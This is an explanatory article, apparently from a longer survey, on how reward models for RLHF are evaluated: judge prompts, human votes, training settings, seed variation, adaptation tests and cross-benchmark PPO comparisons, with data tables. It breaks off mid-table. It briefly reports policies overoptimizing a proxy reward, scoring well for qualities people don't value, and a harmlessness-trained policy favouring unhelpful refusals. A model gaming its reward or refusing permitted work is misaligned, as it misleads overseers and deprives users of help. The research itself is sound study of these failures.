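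Arena-Hard works like AlpacaEval but uses difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena and gives the judge different instructions. Frick and colleagues tried both sets of instructions on PPE. The table shows how often each judge chose the response that voters preferred or the response that was correct.

| Judge | Instructions | Agreement with human votes | Correct response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Arena-Hard | 67.3% | 68% |
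| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | Arena-Hard | 66.5% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval | 62.8% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Arena-Hard | 64.3% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 59% |

The Arena-Hard instructions made every judge 4 to 9 points better at spotting correct answers, but did not consistently make it agree more with the voters. These judges date from 2024, and current ones are probably more accurate.

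As with reward models, a judge's errors on single answers can cancel out over many prompts. GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard instructions matched only 67.7% of individual votes, yet its ranking of 20 language models was almost the same as the voters' (rank correlation 0.96). But those models ranged from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o. Policies trained from the same starting model are much more alike, so a small bias in the judge could determine their order. The risk is greatest when the reward model was trained on the judge's own preferences, because the policy may then score well with the judge for qualities that people don't care about.

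### Task benchmarks and human votes

Scores on benchmarks with checkable answers don't depend on a judge's preferences. Malik and colleagues averaged each policy's scores on nine such benchmarks. Their starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data as their reward models scored 60.3. Policies trained with good and bad reward models may therefore differ by only a few points. These benchmarks also miss qualities such as tone, as do ranking tests that use verified answers. Even correctness can be hard to score, because a program has to find the final answer in the response, and Malik and colleagues dropped one benchmark because of problems with this step.

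Human votes are a more direct measure, but they are expensive and imprecise. Frick and colleagues collected 12,190 blind votes on policies trained with nine reward models, and the 95% confidence intervals were still about ±10 Arena points. On the usual scale for such scores, a policy that leads by 10 points wins about 51.4% of its comparisons. The intervals cover only randomness in the voting. The researchers trained one policy with each reward model, so the intervals don't show how much the scores would change if training were repeated.

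Voters may also reward an attractive style or miss an error. Frick and colleagues therefore computed a second set of scores, statistically adjusted for style, which correlated slightly less with their human-preference benchmark. Gao and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Neither human votes nor a gold model trained on human labels can reveal that mistake.

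### Settings that can reverse a comparison

Even with a perfect judge, the training settings can determine which reward model performs better. In a hypothetical example, suppose the RL formula has α = 1 and β = 0.4 for reward model A, and α = 0.8 and β = 0.25 for reward model B.

| | Gold score at KL = 4 | Gold score at KL = 64 | Highest gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.45 | 1.35 | 1.79, at KL = 20 |
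| Model B | 1.25 | 2.24 | 2.26, at KL = 81 |

Model A performs better if training stops early, and model B performs better if it continues. The KL penalty is one setting that controls how far the policy moves during training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on that distance, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping sooner. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other settings. Malik and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.05 and repeated the runs of some poorly performing reward models at 0.0325 to check that the penalty was not causing the poor performance.

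The same KL penalty weight can affect reward models differently, because their scores are on different scales. With a weight of 0.05 and a KL divergence of 10, the penalty is 0.5. That is small if a reward model's scores for one prompt typically differ by 10, but large if they differ by 1. Wang and colleagues therefore standardised every reward, using the mean and variance of the previous 1,000 scores, and multiplied the result by 10. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most runs. They expected the reward scale to make almost no difference in those runs, because their optimiser, Adam, compensates for the overall size of the loss.

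Testers also have to choose which checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, to report. Wang and colleagues saved one every 200 steps and kept the one with the best reward score on validation prompts. This method doesn't require a gold standard, but the reward score keeps rising during overoptimization, so it can select a policy whose quality has already fallen well below its peak.

Malik and colleagues instead reported the best intermediate checkpoint across several settings. This shows what a reward model can achieve with careful tuning, but hides any decline later in training. It also favours lucky results. If ten equally good checkpoints have independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring one will score about 1.5 points too high on average. A reward model that gets more attempts than the others therefore has an unfair advantage.

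Correcting for length during training can also change the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. A length correction changed the win rate a policy reached at a given KL divergence, but it did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Length control in training is therefore a separate choice from length control in the judge, and a comparison has to apply both consistently.

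Most tests also keep the reward model fixed, whereas developers may retrain it on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β d log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to d. Under those assumptions, retraining helps most when β is high, so a reward model that is badly overoptimized in a fixed test might do much better if it is retrained.

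### Random variation and cost

Two training runs with identical settings produce different policies, because the policy samples responses at random and the order of the prompts is often random too. A number called the random seed controls these choices, and researchers repeat a run with several seeds to measure the variation. Recent measurements come from supervised fine-tuning and from RL on other tasks, mostly with automatically checked answers, so they give only a rough idea of the variation in RLHF with a learned reward model.

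*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation of the main score was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 for models with 32 billion. In *PRIOR* (2026), three GRPO runs from one starting point had a standard deviation of 0.19 points and three from another had 1.08, so the variation in one set of runs may not predict the variation in another. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical runs, trained on 24 A100 GPUs, whose average scores varied by 1.6 to 2.0 points.

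Differences of this size are comparable to the gap between two good reward models. The error bars papers usually report reflect only the limited number of test questions, so they can understate the variation between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the supervised fine-tuning seed made results vary about twice as much as those error bars implied. *OpenThoughts-Agent*, however, attributes most of the variation on its individual benchmarks to the small number of test tasks.

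Training only one policy per reward can rank the rewards incorrectly. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies with an accuracy reward and with a faithfulness reward, using three seeds for each. On a measure called behavioral dependence, the accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The accuracy reward averaged 0.029, well below the faithfulness reward's 0.084, but it would have ranked first if only the third seed had been run.

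The number of runs a reliable comparison takes depends on how large a difference it has to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a standard statistical rule gives

runs per method ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)².

With a standard deviation of one point, detecting a two-point difference between two reward models takes about four runs per model. For the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues compared, that would mean 68 PPO runs, and detecting a one-point difference would take 272. Frick and colleagues tested only nine reward models because of the expense, and did one DPO run for each.

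## How is adaptation to a new task tested, and what do the tests show?

An adaptation test measures how much task data a general reward model needs to rank responses well on a new task. The tester fine-tunes the model several times, each time on a larger sample of preference pairs from the task, and records its ranking accuracy on other pairs from that task. Plotting accuracy against the number of training pairs gives a learning curve.

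### Reading a learning curve

Testers usually compare the curve with two baselines. The first, a from-scratch model, is an ordinary language model trained only on the same task pairs. If the general reward model beats it, the general training helped. The second is trained on all the available task data and shows how much accuracy more labels could add.

Suppose a developer adapts a general reward model to judge answers for four-year-olds (all numbers here are invented). The model starts at 40% accuracy, because it scores answers like the pigment one higher, and reaches 75% after training on 1,000 pairs. A model trained from scratch reaches 60% after 1,000 pairs and needs 8,000 to reach 75%. The general model leads by 15 points at 1,000 pairs and needs 7,000 fewer pairs to reach 75%. The lead shrinks as both models train on more pairs, so it means little unless the tester also reports the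 number of pairs.

With small samples, the result also depends on which pairs the tester drew, so a careful tester repeats the fine-tuning with several samples of the same size.

### GRAM on summarization and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues trained GRAM in two stages before adapting it to anything. In the first stage, the model saw prompts with two responses each, without labels, and learned to write both responses. With x for the prompt and y₁ and y₂ for the responses, the loss for one pair is

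loss = −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x, y₁).

In the second stage, the model learned from general preference labels to answer "A" or "B". The argument for this order is that the first stage teaches the model which features distinguish one response from another, so later stages need fewer labels because they only have to connect those features to a preference.

To test adaptation, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GRAM on up to 10,000 pairs from each of two tasks, summarization and harmlessness. Annotators had chosen between two summaries of the same text for the first task and between two responses to the same prompt for the second. The full data sets have 92,000 pairs for summarization and 42,000 for harmlessness. On both tasks, 1,000 to 3,000 pairs were enough to produce what Wang and colleagues consider a high-quality reward model. GRAM also beat the models trained from scratch and the other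 general reward models they adapted.

With 3,000 summarization pairs, GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000. Since guessing scores 50%, GRAM achieved about 92% of the full-data model's improvement over chance with about 3% of the labels.

The number of labels GRAM saved is the number of pairs a from-scratch model needs to reach 75.6%, minus 3,000. The first number is unknown, but it might be far below 92,000 because learning curves flatten, so the saving could be much smaller than 89,000 labels.

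Summarization was probably not entirely new to GRAM either. Wang and colleagues filtered summarization data out of their general data for another experiment, so the general data contained some. If the main model was trained on that summarization data, the 75.6% measures how well GRAM specialises in a task it was already trained on, which is easier than learning an unfamiliar one.

### Does pre-training have to resemble the task?

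The experiment with the filtered data tested how much the first stage helps when its data are more or less similar to the task. Three versions of GRAM each trained on 100,000 unlabelled pairs and then on 5,000 labelled summarization pairs. A fourth model trained only on labelled summarization pairs.

| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summarization |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summarization filtered out | 67.4% |
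| General, including summarization | 71.6% |
| Summarization only | 74.7% |

Pairs unrelated to summarization added 10.9 points, or 60% of the 18.2-point gain, and using pairs closer to the task added the other 7.3. Unlabelled pairs are easy to produce because a language model can generate both responses, so a developer with a small labelling budget could start by generating pairs for the new task.

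The GRAM versions in the table had less general training than the model in the main experiment, which helps explain why these figures seem to conflict with the 75.6% that model reached with only 3,000 summarization labels. The main model was first trained on 400,000 general pairs without their labels, and then on the same pairs with them. The versions in the table were trained on a quarter as many unlabelled pairs and then on the summarization labels, with no general labelled stage in between. The two experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the extra pairs and how much from the general labels.

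How closely training data matches the task may matter less than the quality of the data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from public forums, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. A model trained on pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, scored 84.4 on RewardBench. One trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 83.3, although most of RewardBench is not about mathematics. Models trained on Reddit and Quora, which cover a wide range of topics, scored 77.0 and 69.0 respectively.

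The two results are compatible because GRAM's experiment used unlabelled pairs and tested one narrow task, whereas WorldPM's used votes and tested general preferences. A model can learn from a mathematics board to prefer correct and complete answers, which helps on almost any task, but the board contains few examples of good summaries.

WorldPM also tested how the benefit changes with the number of labels. It trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, then fine-tuned them on human preference data sets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. Starting from these models improved many benchmark scores by more than 5%, and some by more than 10% when preference data were scarce. Unlike GRAM's test, this one measured accuracy on benchmarks from other sources, so the gains don't depend on the test pairs resembling the fine-tuning pairs.

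### GRAM-R² on STEM and code

GRAM-R² extends learning from unlabelled data to written reasoning. Wang and colleagues first trained a separate model to explain why a given preference is right, and used it to add rationales to a million labelled pairs. They trained GRAM-R² on these pairs, then used it to label new ones. The separate model wrote rationales for the new labels, and GRAM-R² trained on the results. Three rounds of this added 1.5 million pairs from Stack Exchange.

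Wang and colleagues tested adaptation by fine-tuning GRAM-R² and several other models on pairs from HelpSteer3, a data set of human preferences with written feedback. They used 1,000 to 4,000 pairs about science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and 2,000 to 8,000 pairs about code. GRAM-R² was the most accurate with every amount of training data. With 1,000 STEM pairs, it was 17.1 points more accurate than the model trained from scratch.

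The 17.1-point difference is weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems, because GRAM-R²'s own training ended with fine-tuning on HelpSteer3. If the adaptation test started from the finished model, GRAM-R² had already learned the HelpSteer3 annotators' preferences, probably from the same 1,000 pairs and many others, while the from-scratch model had seen only the 1,000. The test pairs came from a held-out validation set, so GRAM-R² had not memorised the answers, but the task wasn't new to it. Repeating the test with the version from before that fine-tuning would show how much of the difference remains.

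The Stack Exchange pairs may also have helped, since the site has many questions about science and programming. That would fit GRAM's result that unlabelled data help more when they come from the task.

### Adaptation without task labels

Sometimes a developer has prompts from a new task but no preferences. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) proposes training on labelled pairs from an old task and unlabelled text from the new one. One part of the loss trains the model to order the old pairs correctly. The other makes its internal representations of the two tasks similar, so that what it learns about preferences in the old task should carry over to the new one. This can work only if people want similar things in both tasks, so it would not help with the four-year-olds, who need the opposite of what the old annotators preferred.

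Another option is to generate the preference labels. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes a procedure in which a larger language model answers each new prompt. Its answer is labelled as preferred and the data set's original answer as rejected. The reward model may learn to recognise the larger model's style, because style alone is enough to tell the two answers apart in every pair.

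#### Written criteria

A third way to adapt a reward model, if it is generative, is to describe the new task in words. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that grades one response at a time against written criteria. People write one or two main criteria for each type of task, such as "usefulness" for chat. The model adds one to three more for each prompt, then writes an assessment and a grade.

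PaTaRM learns to grade responses from preference pairs, so people don't have to supply numerical ratings. During training, it grades both responses in a pair several times. Training rewards a grade for the preferred response if it is higher than the rejected response's average grade, and a grade for the rejected response if it is lower than the preferred response's average. The reward is slightly larger when the margin is larger.

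In one example, a user asks for an easy way to clean a showerhead, and PaTaRM grades two answers. The first, which suggests soaking it in vinegar, gets 9 for usefulness, 8 for simplicity and 7 for safety, with an overall grade of 8.3. The plain average is 8.0, so the model weighted the criteria itself. The second, which suggests scrubbing with a brush, gets 4.8 overall, but PaTaRM also judged it on comprehensiveness. Two responses to the same prompt may therefore be judged on different criteria, which makes their grades harder to compare.

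To test adaptation, Jian and colleagues left out instruction following when they trained the reward model PaTaRM. They then wrote two criteria for grading this task, one about covering everything the prompt asks for and one about respecting its constraints, and trained policies with GRPO using PaTaRM's grades as the reward. The table compares these policies with others trained on the same prompts. The scores come from IFEval and from InfoBench, which breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 questions. Skywork is a discriminative reward model with 8 billion parameters.

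| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, InfoBench | Qwen3-14B, IFEval | Qwen3-14B, InfoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 66.7 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.4 | 71.8 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| GRPO with Skywork | 46.7 | 78.7 | 89.8 | 87.8 |
| GRPO with PaTaRM | 49.2 | 84.3 | 90.9 | 89.2 |

PaTaRM produced the best policy in every column. With the stronger Qwen3-14B, its leads over Skywork are only 1.1 and 1.4 points, which random variation between training runs could explain. One published Skywork result also looks wrong. The Qwen2.5-7B policy is listed with an overall InfoBench score of 78.7, but that score should lie between its 77.1 on the easy instructions and its 73.6 on the hard ones.

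The experiment shows that PaTaRM can train a policy on a task left out of PaTaRM's own training data. It does not show that the written criteria made this possible, because Skywork differs from PaTaRM in its base model and training data, not only in lacking criteria. Jian and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with best-of-8 sampling, using discriminative models that they trained from the same Qwen3 models and on the same data as PaTaRM.

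| Method of choosing from eight Qwen3-4B responses | IFEval (whole prompts) | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 66.5 | 84.1 |
| Discriminative model, 8B | 76.5 | 84.2 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 78.6 | 87.1 |

On IFEval, the discriminative model gained 10 points over random choice without any written criteria, and PaTaRM added only 2 more. On InfoBench, the discriminative model hardly helped, and PaTaRM gained 3 points. When GPT-4o mini wrote the responses, the discriminative model was slightly better than PaTaRM on IFEval (80.4 against 79.9). Ordinary preference data therefore seems to give a reward model some of what it needs to judge instruction following, and PaTaRM's advantage depends on the benchmark and the policy.

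Jian and colleagues also varied the criteria, but on RewardBench rather than the new task. PaTaRM scored 80.4 with only the human-written criteria, 81.2 with only the criteria it generated, and 81.4 with both. Measuring what the criteria contribute to adaptation would require training policies on instruction following with and without the two criteria written for that task.

### Do ranking scores predict adaptability?

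Ranking scores may not predict how well a model adapts, because they reflect how it currently weighs the features of a response, whereas adaptation depends on which features it can detect. Suppose two general reward models both prefer the pigment answer over "Because it gets colder." One detects how hard a text is to read and treats difficulty as a sign of quality, while the other does not detect difficulty at all. They make the same mistake on the ranking test, but a few hundred pairs could correct the first model, while the second would have to learn a new feature.

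Wang and colleagues removed parts of GRAM's training and measured both RewardBench accuracy and adaptation to summarization. One variant kept only the first term of the pre-training loss, so it learned to write a single response but not a second one given the first. It lost 1.9 points on RewardBench, which a developer looking only at that benchmark might have dismissed as minor, but Wang and colleagues describe its decline in adaptation as particularly pronounced.

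The ranking score did move in the same direction as adaptation, and the results for other variants are consistent with this. Without the first stage, GRAM lost 3.9 points on RewardBench, and its performance declined substantially overall. Without the second stage, it performed comparably to the full model in both ranking and adaptation, even though it had seen no general preference labels. In this experiment, ranking accuracy poorly reflected the size of one drop in adaptation, but it was not higher for a model that adapted badly than for one that adapted well.

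Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary generative reward model on the same million labelled pairs as GRAM-R². It scored 79.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o, but they report that its performance degraded significantly in best-of-N sampling and in adaptation to STEM and code. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model had learned peculiarities of its training pairs that don't hold elsewhere, but they did not test that explanation separately. GRAM-R²'s exposure to HelpSteer3 probably widened the gap between the two models in adaptation.

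In PaTaRM's experiments, a discriminative model built on Qwen3-14B beat PaTaRM on RewardBench, 89.9 to 87.2. On RM-Bench it scored 70.9, well below PaTaRM's 80.3 and also below the 73.2 that Qwen3-14B scored before any reward training. Jian and colleagues call this negative transfer. The result bears on adaptability only indirectly, because both benchmarks test ranking and neither involves fine-tuning, but it shows that training can raise a model's score on one ranking test while lowering it on another.

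All this evidence comes from a few models, mostly compared with their developers' baselines. A stronger test would be to fine-tune a dozen or more reward models on the same pairs from several tasks, then correlate their ranking scores from before fine-tuning with their accuracy afterwards. Until such a test is run, a developer who plans to adapt a reward model would do better to run a small adaptation test, with perhaps 1,000 pairs, than to pick the model that leads a ranking benchmark.

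### From an adapted model to a better policy

Most adaptation tests measure only ranking accuracy on the new task, so they have the weaknesses of any ranking test. The test pairs also usually come from the same source as the fine-tuning pairs, so a model can do well by learning the habits of one group of annotators or the style of one set of responses. This may not help it score responses from a policy in training, which soon look different from those in the test.

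Training a policy with the adapted model is a more direct test. WorldPM's developers fine-tuned the model on preference data and used it in GRPO. Results on their in-house evaluations improved by 4% to 8% over the same pipeline without WorldPM, and results on public benchmarks also improved. The gains show that a pre-trained reward model can still be useful after fine-tuning and RL, though other researchers cannot repeat the in-house evaluations.

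The 2026 study of domain shift also includes this step, training a reward model on its manufactured pairs and then optimising a policy on prompts from the new domain. PaTaRM's instruction-following experiment ends with trained policies too, but its reward model adapted through criteria, not fine-tuning. Tracing the whole learning curve this way would mean training one policy for each number of labels, which would show whether the last few points of ranking accuracy, which require the most labels, affect the policy.

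### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning a model for one task can make it worse at others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This may not matter to a developer who keeps a separate reward model for each task, but RLHF often mixes many kinds of prompts. A reward model adapted to judge answers for four-year-olds might start preferring "Because it gets colder" for botany students too. Wang and colleagues report GRAM's accuracy on summarization and harmlessness after adaptation, but not how well it still judged other tasks.

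*RL's Razor* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with RL on language models and simulated robots. Models that learned a new task through supervised fine-tuning consistently forgot a substantial amount, whereas those trained with RL kept their earlier abilities nearly unchanged. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task. Developers usually adapt reward models with supervised training on preference pairs, so these results suggest that reward models would also forget some of what they had learned.

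*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) provides the closest measurement for preferences. It used DPO to train policies on one kind of preference and then another. The log-ratios in the DPO loss serve as the policy's implicit reward. After training on harmlessness, this implicit reward ordered only 38.1% of helpfulness pairs correctly. Further training on helpfulness raised that to 57.8%, while the average margin between good and bad responses on harmlessness fell from 0.925 to 0.707. The policy still ordered most harmlessness pairs correctly, so it had only partly forgotten the earlier preference.

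The 38.1% result matters most for adaptation because it shows that a model trained only on harmlessness preferred the less helpful response more often than not, perhaps because refusals are harmless and seldom helpful. GRAM's harmlessness test used preferences from the same Anthropic research project. A separate reward model that has already learned general preferences might be less prone to this than a policy trained on harmlessness first, but accuracy on harmlessness pairs alone would not show whether it is.

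Researchers have proposed ways to limit the damage. *HPSv3++* (2026), a reward model for generated images, learns from newer image generators using orthogonal gradient descent, which removes the part of each update that would change the model's outputs on the old data. *FLoRA* (2025) adapts reward functions for sequences of actions, such as a robot's movements, through a small low-rank change to the network, and reports that this prevents catastrophic forgetting. Neither paper deals with text responses, so it is unclear how much these methods would help a reward model for language.

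Checking for forgetting takes much less work than preventing it. A tester can run a general benchmark such as RewardBench 2 before and after fine-tuning and report both scores next to the accuracy on the new task. This requires no new labels and no policy training.

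## Do the settings agree when the same reward models are tested in more than one?

Comparing scores across papers rarely answers this question, because the policies, prompts and judges differ as well as the reward models. It is better to look at papers that test the same reward models in several settings. Wang and colleagues did this with GRAM and later with GRAM-R², and *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does it with POLAR. In all three papers, the team's own model does best in most tests. Developers have an incentive to keep improving their own model until it does, so the ranking of the other models is better evidence of whether the settings agree.

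### GRAM and its baselines

To isolate the effect of the training method, Wang and colleagues trained GRAM and six simpler reward models on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of general preference data. Two of the six are a plain discriminative model and a plain generative one (G-Baseline). The other four each add a technique to limit overfitting. D-Freeze and G-Freeze freeze part of the network, D-Regularization adds a text-generation term to the loss, and G-Label Smoothing uses label smoothing.

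They measured ranking accuracy on 1,000 other pairs from Unified-Feedback, which are in-distribution, and on two out-of-distribution tests, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, the second of which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Even among these ranking tests, the better type of model depended on the test. With 8 billion parameters, the plain discriminative model scored higher than the plain generative one in distribution (69.3% to 66.8%) but lower on RewardBench (74.1% to 80.0%).

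Wang and colleagues report AlpacaEval win rates after PPO with five of the 8B reward models. Before PPO, the policy won 4.56% of its comparisons, or 3.08% with length control.

| Reward model | In-distribution accuracy | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment | PPO win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Regularization | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 5.32 | 4.13 |
| G-Baseline | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 6.75 | 5.80 |
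| G-Freeze | 65.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 8.01 | 7.82 |
| G-Label Smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 8.82 | 7.94 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 12.63 | 11.12 |

The rank correlation with PPO win rate is 0.9 for RewardBench, 0.3 for HHH-Alignment and −0.1 for the in-distribution test. Wang and colleagues don't report these correlations, which were calculated from their published scores for five models. Length-controlled win rates rank the policies in the same order, so they give the same correlations.

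RewardBench ranks the five reward models in the same order as their policies' win rates, except that it swaps G-Freeze and G-Label Smoothing. Those two win rates differ by only 0.8 points, and another training run could reverse their order. The in-distribution ranking differs from the win-rate ranking mainly because it puts D-Regularization first, although that model trained the worst of the five policies. D-Regularization's lead over GRAM on the in-distribution test could be chance, because accuracy near 70% on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.4 points, but its 7.3-point lead over G-Freeze is too large to be chance.

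Five models are too few to establish much. Of the 120 ways to order them, 5 give a correlation of at least 0.9, so a random order would reach that about 4% of the time. About a third of random orders would give at least 0.3. The HHH-Alignment result also depends heavily on GRAM. The other four models score within 0.8 points of one another on that test, and without GRAM the correlation falls from 0.3 to −0.4. Removing GRAM lowers the RewardBench correlation only to 0.8.

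Wang and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling by having each reward model choose among up to 244 answers per prompt. They scored the choices with two other models, a proxy trained on Unified-Feedback and a gold model trained on AlpacaFarm, whose preference data resemble the test prompts. The discriminative models' choices got high proxy scores but low gold scores. The baselines' gold scores began to fall once the KL divergence passed 3 (about 54 answers per prompt), a decline that GRAM largely avoided.

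Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with the pairwise results. Some of the consistency is expected, though, because the proxy model learned from the same data source as the in-distribution test.

The baselines overoptimized sooner in PPO than in best-of-N. Their gold scores started to fall early in training while their proxy scores rose, whereas GRAM's gold score kept rising. Part of GRAM's lead in win rate may therefore come from keeping the checkpoint with the best reward score, which does more harm when quality peaks early.

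The policies responded differently to two sample prompts. When asked for a verse of a pop song, the policy trained with D-Regularization refused on copyright grounds and then repeated the word "copyrighted", while the G-Freeze policy kept repeating "is". When asked whether native Australians were really prisoners of England, the GRAM policy corrected the false premise. The G-Baseline and G-Freeze policies did too, but the G-Label Smoothing policy accepted it despite its higher win rate. Wang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate GRAM's advantage, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

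The choice of reward models also limits the comparison. On RewardBench, three open models trained on other data scored between 89.0% and 90.4%, above GRAM's 85.1%, but none appears in the PPO results. If PPO produced worse policies with these models than with GRAM, RewardBench and PPO would agree less. The 8B results may not hold at other sizes. Freezing raised the generative model's RewardBench score by 2.6 points at 8B parameters but lowered it by 2.0 points at 3B.

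### GRAM-R²

Wang and colleagues again ran PPO with five reward models to evaluate GRAM-R². D-Baseline and G-Baseline are plain models trained on the same million labelled pairs as GRAM-R². GRAM-Qwen3-8B uses the original GRAM method with a different base model, and the Skywork model is an open discriminative reward model from another team.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPO win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
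|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM-Qwen3-8B | 68.3 | 67.8 | 12.17 | 10.96 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 62.5 | 9.82 | 8.03 |
| D-Baseline | 76.0 | 74.4 | 10.22 | 7.36 |
| G-Baseline | 79.2 | 76.9 | 11.62 | 10.24 |
| GRAM-R² | 85.7 | 81.0 | 15.62 | 13.80 |

The rank correlation with PPO win rate, calculated the same way, is 0.4 for RM-Bench and 0.7 for JudgeBench. Without GRAM-R², the correlations fall to −0.2 and 0.4.

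GRAM-Qwen3-8B accounts for most of the disagreement. It has the lowest RM-Bench score of the five, but the policy trained with it ranked second. Its narrow lead over G-Baseline in PPO could be random variation. D-Baseline is 7.7 points more accurate on RM-Bench, but GRAM-Qwen3-8B leads it in PPO by 2.0 points, or 3.6 with length control, which is less likely to be random. These two models differ in type, base model and training data, so the result doesn't show which of these differences led to the better policy.

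JudgeBench scores may overstate how well the models trained on the million pairs can judge. The 3B version of G-Baseline scored 90.4% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, while RRM-32B, a reasoning reward model about ten times as large, scored 79.9%. Overlap between the training pairs and JudgeBench could explain this gap, but so could training data that happen to suit these questions.

Wang and colleagues tested best-of-N selection on PPE's sets of 32 answers. Several reward models selected worse answers as the number of samples grew. This was clearest on the MBPP programming problems, where the Skywork model's selections became much worse. GRAM-R² continued to perform well across the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues say that models such as Skywork's generalize poorly to the answers found in specific tasks. The policy trained with the Skywork model also had the lowest raw win rate on AlpacaEval,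 but AlpacaEval consists mostly of general requests, so that result does not confirm the weakness on specific tasks.

PPO with G-Baseline produced a better policy than PPO with D-Baseline or the Skywork model, even though G-Baseline declined in best-of-N and adaptation. If those three were the only options, a developer who rejected G-Baseline after the best-of-N test would have chosen a worse reward model for PPO.

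Results from the two GRAM papers are also roughly comparable, since the starting policy has the same win rates in both. The policy trained with G-Baseline won 6.75% of comparisons in the first paper. In the second, where G-Baseline was trained on a million pairs from six sources instead of 400,000 from one, the policy won 11.62%, close to GRAM's 12.63%. Wang and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, so the data may not account for the whole gain. The comparison still fits their claim that GRAM needs fewer labels, but it also suggests that a plain generative model with more labels can nearly match GRAM in PPO.

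### POLAR

POLAR receives a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and scores how well the candidate matches the reference. Dou and colleagues pre-trained it on answers from 184 language models and training checkpoints. It learned to score a pair of answers higher when both came from the same model than when they came from different models. They then fine-tuned it on 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that people had ranked.

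In one of their examples, the question was how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference answer was "There are 3 'r's in the word 'strawberry'". POLAR-7B gave 0.69 to an answer identical to the reference, −6.48 to a correct answer that spelled out the counting, and −9.52 to a short wrong answer. Both correct answers scored above the wrong one, but the gap between the two correct answers (7.17) is more than twice the gap between the longer correct answer and the wrong one (3.04). In RL, such scores would push a policy strongly towards the reference's wording as well as towards the right number.

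Dou and colleagues trained four policies with PPO against the same seven reward models. The table gives each policy's average score across 20 benchmarks. The number at the end of each reward model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Reward model | InternLM3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.49 | 47.36 | 54.95 | 64.49 |
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | 57.82 | 48.06 | 54.95 | 64.29 |
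| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 58.09 | 47.70 | 56.15 | 65.25 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 57.92 | 49.22 | 57.04 | 66.08 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 58.34 | 49.44 | 57.84 | 66.64 |
| WorldPM-72B | 60.49 | 49.64 | 58.83 | 67.15 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 62.60 | 52.71 | 60.35 | 68.55 |
| POLAR-7B | 63.18 | 56.33 | 60.90 | 70.47 |

The largest reward model, WorldPM-72B, never produced the best policy. Policies trained with POLAR-1.8B, which has one fortieth of the parameters, scored 1.4 to 3.1 points higher each time. Larger models did not reliably produce better policies among the older reward models either. InternLM2-Reward-20B produced a worse policy than Skywork-Reward-8B in three of four cases, and on Llama it did worse than the 7B version.

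The same four reward models lead in the same order for every policy. Dou and colleagues averaged over several random seeds, which makes this result more reliable than one from single runs. But the averages hide large disagreements between benchmarks, even between AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which both use an AI judge.

| Reward model | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | InternLM3-8B, AlpacaEval | InternLM3-8B, Arena-Hard |
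|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 42.3 | 37.0 | 56.7 | 51.8 | 40.8 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 51.7 | 37.3 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 58.4 | 47.3 |
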